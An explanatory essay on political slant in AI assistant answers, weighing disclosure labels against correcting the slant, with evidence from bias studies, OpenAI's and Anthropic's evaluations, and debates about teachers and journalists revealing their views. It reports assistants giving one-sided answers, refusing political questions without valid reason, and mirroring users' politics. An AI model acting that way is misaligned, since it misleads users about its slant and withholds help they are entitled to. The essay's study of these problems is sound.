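# Should AI assistants tell users which way their answers lean?

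## What slant in an AI answer is and the ways to disclose it

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People ask these assistants about politics as well as homework and recipes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their choice at an election.

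Slant is the tendency of an AI assistant's answers to favour one side of an issue, such as immigration or the death penalty, whether or not anyone intended it. Because a slanted assistant can shift its users' opinions, some researchers have proposed that it disclose the slant to them.

### How a true answer can lean

An answer can be slanted without containing a factual error. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists one-sided framing and selective evidence among the forms that bias can take "even when individual facts are correct".

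Slant is most visible when an answer takes a side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models. Asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition because the death penalty gives people no second chance. The raters saw this answer as left-leaning, but it is hard to call it false. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, describes the death penalty as a topic on which people might agree about the basic facts and disagree about which values matter most.

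The Alibaba answer also left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder. Such omissions slant an answer even when it takes no stance, and so does giving the two sides unequal space. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, tested for both. Using a list of 243 arguments on 28 debate topics, including capital punishment, they checked which arguments eight models raised, how many words each one got and which came first. They also checked whether the model asserted an argument or raised it only to reject it. Even when allowed 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on average, so some selection is unavoidable. The concern is selection that favours one side, and in this test the models favoured the libertarian side on social questions and the left on economic ones. When an answer to a social question opened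 with an authoritarian argument, the model dismissed that argument 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings.

Uneven emphasis is not always a fault, though. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured how much attention an argument received and did not judge whether it was sound. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, giving both sides equal space creates false balance, which is also misleading.

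Single words can tilt an answer too. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The policy question is the same with either phrase, but each phrase is associated with one side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants its assistant to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones "where possible". The qualification is sensible, since some disputes have no word that both sides accept.

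The sources an answer cites can also be slanted. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. (NewsGuard sells source labels, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.) But sources don't reliably show an answer's stance. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets when answering political quizzes but still scored as liberal.

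### Where slant comes from

Part of the slant comes from the text that models learn from. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open models and sorted them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the training text correlated strongly with the models' stances (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This covers only a few issues and a few small models, but it is consistent with models picking up the slant of their training text.

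At a later stage, developers ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues ran three public reward models on 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, although the lean was weakest, or even reversed, on taxes and the death penalty. The team then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using data from which they had removed the political content they could find. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases, and the researchers could not fully explain why. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning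 Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a more philosophical explanation, arguing that the aims developers train for, such as harmlessness, already contain moral assumptions that correlate with left-liberal principles.

Developers also intervene directly, for example through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic uses one to ask Claude for balanced information on political questions. Intervention can also make answers less balanced. Brookings reports that in July 2025 a user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day a new version named low fertility rates instead.

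The last source of slant is the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped one contested term for its rival in otherwise matching questions. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved towards a user's politics when the researchers supplied a biography that stated them. In real use an assistant may remember such details from earlier chats, and most audits ignore this. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an attempt to measure the effect of memory, in which 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. If answers vary with the person asking, one label for the whole assistant will be wrong for some of its users.

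### The forms a disclosure can take

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use "output transparency" to mean labelling a biased answer as non-neutral. The label can range from a mild disclaimer to an explicit acknowledgement of bias. They treat describing the whole assistant's bias as a separate technique. Counting both proposals like these and what companies already do, there are six forms of disclosure to consider.

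| Form | Who writes it | When the user sees it | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean label | The assistant, its developer or an outside rater | With the answer, or once for the whole assistant | This answer, or this assistant, tends towards a given side |
| Contested-framing flag | Usually the assistant | Inside the answer, beside the disputed word or premise | People dispute this wording, and the rival wording is this |
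| Opinion-spread statement | The assistant, drawing on a poll or a survey of experts | Inside the answer | Opinion divides in these proportions, according to this source |
| General warning | The developer | Under every conversation, whatever the topic | AI answers may be biased or selective |
| Outside rating of cited sources | A separate rating body | Beside each link, if the user has the tool | This outlet is reliable or unreliable, or leans a certain way |
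| Published documents | The developer | Only if the user goes looking | The assistant works under these instructions and got these test scores |

The invented answer below to "Should the death penalty be abolished?" illustrates the differences. The campaign group it cites and the sample disclosures discussed after it are also invented.

> Yes. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and no appeal can undo a state killing. Most countries have given up the practice, in law or in fact. In the United States, capital cases also tend to cost more than cases in which prosecutors seek life imprisonment. (Source: Justice Without Killing)

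The factual statements are true, but the answer opens with a verdict and leaves out retribution, deterrence and victims' families. It also uses a campaigners' phrase, "state killing", and its only source is a campaign group.

A lean label would add a line above or below the answer. On the death penalty, it might read "This answer leans towards abolition" or, more broadly, "This answer leans left." A reader can check the first label against the text. Checking the second also requires deciding whether abolition is a left-wing position, and some conservatives oppose the death penalty too. Another problem is who or what should write the label. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model which examines its own output for bias may amplify that bias, and in 2025 they knew of no classifier designed specifically to evaluate political bias.

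The contested-framing flag goes inside the sentence that uses the disputed term, as in "no appeal can undo a state killing (opponents of the death penalty use this phrase; supporters say 'execution')". It gives the user the other side's term but doesn't change the verdict or add the missing arguments. The assistant can also flag wording in the user's question. If the user had asked whether the government should stop murdering prisoners, the assistant could have pointed out that "murdering" is a loaded word before answering.

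An opinion-spread statement might read, "In a national poll last year, 52% of adults supported the death penalty for murder and 43% opposed it." From this, the user can see that the opening "Yes" is a minority view in that country. Harrison quotes a real sentence of roughly this type from the end of a Google model's balanced answer, which said that US states "remain divided on its use". That sentence lacks the figures and source a reader would need to check it. The choice of population can also introduce slant, because the spread of opinion would differ between American adults, the world's governments and criminologists.

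A general warning is a line such as "AI answers may be biased or leave things out." The notice in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the AI "can make mistakes" is narrower because it concerns accuracy, and the invented answer contains no factual mistake for a careful user to catch. Either line would appear unchanged under a carefully balanced answer. A directional warning adds the direction ("This AI tends to argue for abolition"), so it serves much the same purpose as a lean label.

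An outside rating would appear next to the link, as in "Justice Without Killing: reliability 85 out of 100." NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension now displays its trust scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A fair score could still do little to help the reader recognize slant, because a campaign group that gets its facts right is still arguing for one side. A rating of the group's political lean would help more, but it would cover only the source, not the AI's answer.

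Disclosing slant in published documents does not change what users see on the screen. A curious user might find an instruction to give balanced information on political topics, along with an even-handedness score of 95%. Real documents are similar. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the main instructions for one of its models, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its formal framework for how its models should behave. The published record is incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude about a rule he could not find in the published prompt, and the model replied that the prompt omits further blocks of instructions for particular features.

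Test scores have a different limitation because they are averages. Anthropic gave its models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposing political sides, and had a model grade whether both requests got equally helpful treatment. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, but a model with that score could still give one lopsided answer about executions. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias needs even more care, because it counts responses on every subject and OpenAI says that politically slanted queries are rare.

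The lean label is the only one of the six forms that requires its author to say which side the answer favours. The other five could all be accurate and still leave the user unaware that the text leans towards abolition. The lean label is therefore the most informative form and also the easiest to get wrong.

People who accept that assistants lean disagree about what to do. The case for telling users rests on the claim, defended by Fisher and colleagues, that full neutrality is impossible, so there will always be some slant to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic focus on removing the slant, and OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". A third camp would show the range of views or offer a declared perspective, a viewpoint the user openly chooses for the assistant's answers. Hall worries that an AI with a declared perspective "only tells you things you already believe".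 The camps disagree about whether anyone can measure a lean accurately enough to publish it. They also disagree about whether disclosure gives users discernment, the ability to resist misleading answers while still learning from accurate ones, or only makes them trust everything less. Experience with labels on news and food gives each side some support. Two other open questions are who should write the disclosure and whether a government may require one.

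## The case for telling users which way an answer leans

The case for labelling which way an answer leans rests on three claims. First, developers cannot remove all the slant from an assistant, so some will always reach users. Second, readers cannot guard against a slant they don't notice. Third, an answer that sounds neutral but favours one side misleads readers about its slant. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and some support one kind of label better than another.

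### Why some slant will remain

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why no assistant can fully achieve it. Aiming for neutrality already means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderate views are political views too. Declining to take a position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a developer who achieved neutrality could not prove it, because a test would require knowing either what an answer eventually leads people to do or what the developer really wanted.

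Neutrality is also technically difficult. Language models pick up biases from training text and human ratings. They also choose their words partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds, which matters when reasonable people disagree. But some users want an assistant with opinions, and a list of every viewpoint can overwhelm a reader. Where one side's sources are less accurate, treating the sides equally may also introduce misinformation.

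They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to argue that developers can still approximate it, and they list eight techniques for doing so. They rate each one on utility, safety (avoiding harm to users and others), clarity, fairness (impartial treatment of all viewpoints) and user agency (control over what information one can get). The last column of this table shows where they find each technique lacking.

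| Technique | What it involves | Lacking in |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The assistant offers related information without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The assistant presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The assistant gives a biased answer with a description of its bias | Safety, fairness |
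| Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats different users and comparable topics alike | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | The assistant matches the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the bias of the whole assistant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different biases coexist | Safety, clarity |

A label can show the lean of a single answer, which is a form of output transparency, or of the whole assistant, which is a form of system transparency. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for the whole assistant, modelled on food labels. It would give separate readings for topics such as economic and social questions, and list likely sources of bias, including the make-up of the teams that built and tested the model. The label would vary by country and language. Separate readings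 are a good idea because a single left-right score would hide the difference that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found between social and economic questions.

Transparency fails on fairness in this scheme because labeling a slanted answer doesn't make it less slanted. Uniform neutrality has the fewest negative ratings, but it requires only consistency, and an assistant can be consistently slanted. Disclosure also has a use that the ratings don't capture. A market of differently biased assistants helps only users who know what the biases are, so neutrality through diversity depends on disclosure.

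The argument that neutrality is impossible doesn't by itself show that every answer needs a label, because the remaining slant could be too small to be worth one. When Fisher and colleagues gave several models 3,000 political opinion prompts, GPT-4o presented multiple viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of its answers. Both models are now old, and an answer with several viewpoints can still lean through emphasis. Even so, the gap suggests that some assistants need a label far more than others.

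The argument also creates a problem for labels such as "leans left", which have no reference point if the political spectrum has no neutral point. "This answer leans towards abolition" mostly avoids the problem, because a reader only needs to know the two sides of the death penalty debate. The first claim therefore supports narrow labels better than broad ones.

### Influence the reader does not notice

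The second claim draws on consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and that they use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A shopper who recognises a sales pitch, for example, treats it differently from a friend's recommendation. In the model, coping can mean resisting the pitch or using it to form a better-informed opinion of the product or the seller. Much of the later work on advertising takes a narrower view and assumes that recognition leads to resistance, so that a reader who learns that a post is an advert pushes back against it.

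What people know about persuasion helps them only if something brings it to mind. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a research summary, reports Campbell and Kirmani's (2000) finding that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Someone asking an assistant about the death penalty is poorly placed to infer a motive, because the assistant doesn't appear to be selling anything and the user is busy taking in the answer.

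An outside prompt can make up for some of this. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* found that consumers who focus on avoiding losses were more alert to manipulative advertising than those who focus on possible gains. When the researchers primed people to be suspicious, the gain-focused consumers reacted much like the loss-focused ones. This suggests that labels might help, although judging a brand is very different from judging an argument about executions.

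A more basic difference is that adverts come from persuaders with goals, as the theory assumes, while a slant that a model picked up from its training text may serve nobody's goals. A label stating that the AI is trying to persuade the user would therefore often be false. A lean label only has to show which way the answer leans, and readers can correct for that without knowing whether anyone intended it.

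The moral argument concerns autonomy, a person's ability to reach their own conclusions by weighing reasons. In *Why We Owe it to Students to Take Partisan Stands*, Chambers (2018) argues that teachers who hide their politics risk "subversively coercing" their students, who cannot resist an influence they don't know about. "Coercing" is too strong a word for an AI answer, which a user can ignore or check elsewhere. But the argument doesn't need coercion, because people who don't know that an answer omits one side have no particular reason to look for the other side. Telling them may not be enough, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway even users who know about the bias.

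### Sounding neutral and being neutral

Chambers makes a separate argument, based on honesty. He says that since no teaching is neutral, students who are told that theirs is neutral "are being lied to". An assistant can give the same impression without calling itself neutral, just by keeping a level tone and ending with a remark about both sides.

The invented answer on the death penalty in the previous section opens with "Yes", so an attentive reader knows at once that it takes a side. If a developer deleted the "Yes", replaced "state killing" with "execution" and added "People disagree about this issue" at the end, the answer would sound fairer, and every factual statement in it would still be true. But it would still omit deterrence, retribution and victims' families, and the reader would have fewer clues that anything was missing. The honesty argument therefore applies most strongly to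 answers that sound balanced, where slant is hardest to spot.

The charge of dishonesty is strongest against a developer that has measured a consistent slant in its model and says nothing, because it knows that users are getting a false impression and could correct it. A developer that has never tested for slant may only be careless, and a model with an unintended slant doesn't lie in the ordinary sense. (Whether the developer's silence counts as deception in law is a separate question.) Honesty alone doesn't require telling users which way an answer leans, since the developer could fix the answers instead. But it does count against using a neutral tone to cover a slant that the developer knows about and has not fixed.

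Chambers adds that it is paternalistic to assume students can't cope with hearing a teacher's opinion. He is writing about teenagers, and the point is stronger for adults. A company that knew which way its assistant leaned, but published only a general warning for fear that users would overreact, would be deciding for them what they could handle.

### Whether teachers should reveal their views

Teachers faced this problem long before AI assistants did. Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, described four roles a teacher can take:

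- **Exclusive neutrality:** the teacher keeps controversial issues out of the classroom.
- **Exclusive partiality:** the teacher promotes one side.
- **Neutral impartiality:** the teacher gives competing views a fair hearing and keeps quiet about their own.
- **Committed impartiality:** the teacher gives competing views a fair hearing and also says where they stand.

Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible position, but he did not mean that teachers should campaign. *Shifting Out of "Neutral"* (Kelly and Minnes Brandes, 2001) reports that he wanted them to be "judicious" about when and how they gave an opinion. Its first author, Deirdre Kelly, is a different scholar. She objects that he treats ideas as if they competed on equal terms, when some have powerful institutions behind them.

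The best classroom evidence for disclosure comes from *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure* (Journell, 2016). During the 2012 US presidential election, Journell observed a "neutral" civics teacher who regularly said and did things that favoured Barack Obama's policies. Afterwards he asked 26 honours students how the teacher had voted. Eleven said Obama and could point to something the teacher had said in class. The other 15, more than half the class, had missed the lean. Eight of them said Obama but were guessing or going by the teacher's demographics, and seven were wrong or had no idea.

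In 2008 Journell also studied two teachers who announced their preferred candidate. One of them, an Obama supporter, insulted Republicans in class. Surveys before and after the course showed no shift towards either teacher's politics, and Journell argues that students resist a visible bias more easily than a hidden one. Two classrooms are too few to establish this, and his claim that hidden bias influences students more rests mainly on reasoning, not on measured changes in their opinions.

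*Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) describes unintentional political disclosure, which McAvoy and her co-author Diana Hess call "political seepage". In her example, an economics teacher remarks in passing that all the indicators show the economy improved under Obama, and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. The teacher thinks she is stating a fact, but while some students hear it that way, others hear bias. Research that McAvoy cites found that teachers typically don't remember such slips and believe they keep their politics to themselves.

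AI slant is more like seepage than like a declared vote, because it is unintended and takes the form of information. Seepage also shows the limits of relying on speakers to disclose their leanings, since a teacher who doesn't notice the slip can't warn anyone about it. A model asked to label its own answer may also miss the slant.

McAvoy reports that 79% of the 518 high school students surveyed in a study by Hess and McAvoy thought it fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions. According to *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, about 77% did not expect to adopt a teacher's view after hearing it, and the researchers found no evidence that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. But the 23% who thought they might adopt the view were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Students whose teachers kept their opinions to themselves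 enjoyed having to "think more" and felt more responsible for taking part.

This is a problem for lean labels because the people who know least about politics may also be the most likely to treat a declared position as advice. They are presumably the least able to spot a slant unaided, so they have the most to gain from disclosure. But the students were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly, so the finding is a reason to test labels on such users rather than reject them.

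The approval figures deserve less weight. In a follow-up survey, 297 students agreed with their own teacher's policy on sharing, whatever it was, and only 12 disagreed, which suggests that students get used to either approach. Teachers in the Hess and McAvoy study split evenly. *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* put Kelly's proposal to twelve teachers in a rural American county, and most preferred to act as impartial facilitators. McAvoy rejects a fixed rule and would leave the decision to the teacher's judgement. In a conversation reported by Education Week (2015), she said that good political discussion depended less on students knowing the teacher's view than on the teacher having created a "culture of fairness".

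The classroom debate therefore supports more than a lean label. Kelly's preferred teacher discloses a view and also gives the other side a fair hearing. An assistant that adds "leans towards abolition" to a one-sided answer has done only the first, and most resembles Mr Leander. McAvoy imagines a better disclosure, in which a teacher who opposes a ban on assault rifles says so, admits he is troubled that 54% of Americans support one, and asks the students who agree with him how they would respond. A label modelled on this could read: "This answer leans towards abolition. It leaves out deterrence and the views of victims' families."

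Teachers and AI assistants also differ in scale. McAvoy notes that one teacher's campaign badge is one message among many in a school where other teachers wear rival badges. If every teacher wore the same badge, the school would appear to be taking a side. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most current models had a liberal bias. If most assistants lean the same way, users would learn about the lean from honest labels but wouldn't have many alternatives.

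### Whether journalists should reveal theirs

In *Transparency is the new objectivity* (Joho the Blog, 2009), the writer David Weinberger recalls asking Walter Mears at the 2004 Democratic National Convention whom he supported for president. Mears, a Pulitzer-winning reporter who was blogging the event, answered, "If I tell you, how can you trust what I write?" Weinberger asked how readers could trust Mears if he didn't tell them.

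Weinberger thinks that claiming objectivity hides unavoidable biases and encourages readers to stop asking questions, because an objective source seems to need no checking. In an earlier essay, Weinberger (2005) wrote that objectivity tries to remove the reporter's point of view, while transparency makes it obvious "so we can compensate for it". Jay Rosen, a press critic, similarly criticizes what he calls the "view from nowhere", the stance of a reporter who appears to have no standpoint. He wants journalists to say where they are coming from. Defenders of objectivity answer that reporters show their commitment to balance by keeping their opinions to themselves.

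Weinberger wanted writers to disclose more than their political sympathies. He wanted readers to be able to follow links to the sources, see which disagreements the writer had settled and how, and find the values behind the piece. A human journalist can provide much of this. A language model can link to pages it has retrieved, but its slant may come from training text and human ratings that it can't link to. Telling users which way an answer leans doesn't let them inspect where the slant came from, so Weinberger's argument only partly supports the practice.

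### Whether an assistant has a view to disclose

Unlike teachers and journalists, an assistant does not vote, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a change of wording can reverse its position. A critic can therefore say that "leans left" attributes an outlook to something that doesn't have one.

Supporters reply that a label can describe the text without describing anyone's beliefs. Fisher and colleagues write output transparency as M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}, where x is the user's question, M(x) is what the system returns, yᵢ is an answer with bias i, and b(i) is a description of that bias. No term in the formula represents a belief. The debate about teachers supports the same distinction. EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, observes that a teacher who stays silent about personal beliefs can still steer a discussion through framing, emphasis and the choice of material. AI answers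 lean in the same ways.

A label works well on a single answer and less well on a whole assistant. Knowing how a teacher votes helps students anticipate slanted remarks, because the votes and the remarks both come from a fairly stable outlook. If a model has no such outlook, a general label only summarises its past answers and may be wrong about the next one.

### Judging the speaker instead of the argument

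Mears's worry applies to AI as well. Once readers know which side an answer favours, they may accept or dismiss it for that reason, without considering its content. Journell describes a conservative student in Mr Leander's class who said that the teacher had made him "more of a Republican" because the bias was so easy to see. Journell presents this as evidence that students can resist a biased teacher, but it could equally show a student reacting against the teacher without weighing the arguments.

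When people don't know someone's politics, they guess, and they can guess wrong. Journell quotes Meira Levinson, a former teacher who kept her politics private. Many of her students assumed she was a Republican, partly because she was white and they took her to be wealthy. Users can make the same kind of mistake about an assistant. Someone who judged Truth Search by its owner would expect conservative answers, yet it scored as liberal on political quizzes. An accurate label would at least correct that mistake.

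A better reply is that readers can only judge the arguments they see. They can assess the claim that no appeal can undo an execution, whoever or whatever wrote it. But if the answer leaves out an argument about deterrence, they can't tell from the text that it is missing. Careful readers therefore also need information about the source to allow for slant by omission.

This reply justifies only some labels. "Leans left" may lead a conservative to reject the accurate point about appeals and a liberal to accept the whole answer without reading it. A label that lists the missing arguments gives both readers the same arguments to look up.

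## The case for removing the slant instead of labelling it

If a developer can list the arguments an answer leaves out, it can usually put them into the answer. The best label in the previous section listed deterrence and the views of victims' families as missing from an answer on the death penalty. Two more sentences about these points in the answer would have made the label unnecessary and also reached people who skip labels.

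People who favour removing the slant treat it as a defect in the product. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, OpenAI has consistently described biases in its system as "bugs, not features". Users normally expect a software company to fix a known bug rather than warn them about it and leave it in place.

### How a label could become an excuse

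A label leaves the hardest work to the user. Someone told that an answer leans towards abolishing the death penalty still has to find the case for keeping it and decide how far to discount the case against it. Users who know little about politics would probably struggle to do this at all. Every user must also do it separately, whereas a developer can remove the slant once for everyone.

A label also gives the developer a reply to complaints. "Leans left" would apply to a one-sided answer on tariffs as well as one on executions, so a company that used the label would have less reason to find out which answers were worst. The Obama supporter in Journell's study had announced his preference, but that didn't make his insults about Republicans any fairer.

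A label could also encourage developers to remove the slant, because a company that had to put "leans left" beside its answers would have an obvious commercial reason to change them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry no such label, so they offer no evidence of whether labels would do more to encourage fixes or to excuse inaction. Calling a label an excuse is fair when a developer could fix its answers but prefers not to, and much less fair when it has tried and failed. Whether the criticism is fair therefore depends on how far developers have got, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their aims and some scores.

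### What the two companies ask of their models

OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that in 2025 OpenAI used the Spec to tell ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view" on political questions. OpenAI describes this objectivity as a default "with the user in control", so users can still get a one-sided explanation if they ask for one.

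OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now follows five values. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's notices, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new edition also adds guidance on memory and personalization, which could affect slant if an assistant adapts its answers to what it remembers about a user's politics.

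In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness for political questions, where people argue about the difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August edition had already clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule would cover a question that assumes something untrue about immigrants.

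Anthropic says its constitution describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, and has final authority over all its other guidance. In November 2025, Anthropic also published guidance on politics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. The standard is the Ideological Turing Test, which a model passes if it describes each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

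Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed by rewarding it during training for answers that come closer to a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving an opinion. Anthropic calls the process experimental. The standards apply only on Anthropic's own platforms, and businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own perspectives, so Anthropic's correction may not reach everyone who uses the model.

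### How OpenAI scores political bias

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, contains about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes such as gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On the US border, the neutral question is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question is about why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one opens with "Our country is being invaded". The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts are supposed to stay the same across all five.

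Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer for five faults:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer mirrors and amplifies the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer stresses one legitimate perspective or omits others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
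- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a valid reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that slant remains. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, with a stronger effect for liberal questions than for conservative ones.

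This is good evidence of improvement by OpenAI's own definition, but that definition doesn't fit slant well. Invalidation, escalation and refusal mostly concern how the model treats the user. A model could avoid all three and still favour abolition in every answer about the death penalty. Edwards (2025) similarly argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that a close reading of the company's paper reveals something different from what its talk of objectivity suggests. The test also excludes web search, so it can't detect a slanted choice of sources. The scores have also quickly become dated, since OpenAI scheduled all four tested models for retirement from ChatGPT by the end of August 2026.

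### How Anthropic scores it

Anthropic published its own test a month later. It uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one on Democratic and one on Republican healthcare policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, was whether both requests got answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two measures were how often a model acknowledged opposing arguments and how often it refused.

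Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four scores as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

The scores for opposing arguments were much lower. Opus 4.1, the highest scorer, acknowledged the other side in only 46% of its responses. The two results are compatible because the even-handedness score compares the two responses in a pair. A model that writes a one-sided essay for abolition and an equally good one-sided essay for the death penalty gets a full score. That is reasonable when users have asked for persuasive essays, but a person who sends only one request sees only one of the two essays.

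Anthropic's test also has smaller problems. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it says system prompts can noticeably affect the results. The test focuses on current US politics. It also looks at only one reply to one short request, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

Both companies rely on AI graders. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers, and it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they both miss the same bias. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall doubts that models can reliably detect biases from their own training. He reports that AI grades of political bias often differ from what Americans perceive in the same text.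 He also thinks the public is unlikely to trust scores that companies give their own products, however careful the method.

### What American readers saw

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked people instead. Their study produced the Alibaba answer on the death penalty. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, or about 18 each. Respondents compared pairs of anonymous answers and said whether one was more biased, both were biased or neither was, then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model.

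On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Harrison reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-largest perceived slant, despite the company's promises of unbiased output. Models from Google and DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

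According to Fox Business, respondents thought OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. They thought an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither on 21. The difference supports the case for correction, because it suggests that a capable model need not lean as far as o3 did.

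The researchers then tried simply instructing the models to be neutral. Respondents perceived less slant in the new answers, thought their quality was higher and were more likely to trust them. They also said they would be more likely to use a model that answered this way. The reduction in perceived slant was especially large among Republicans.

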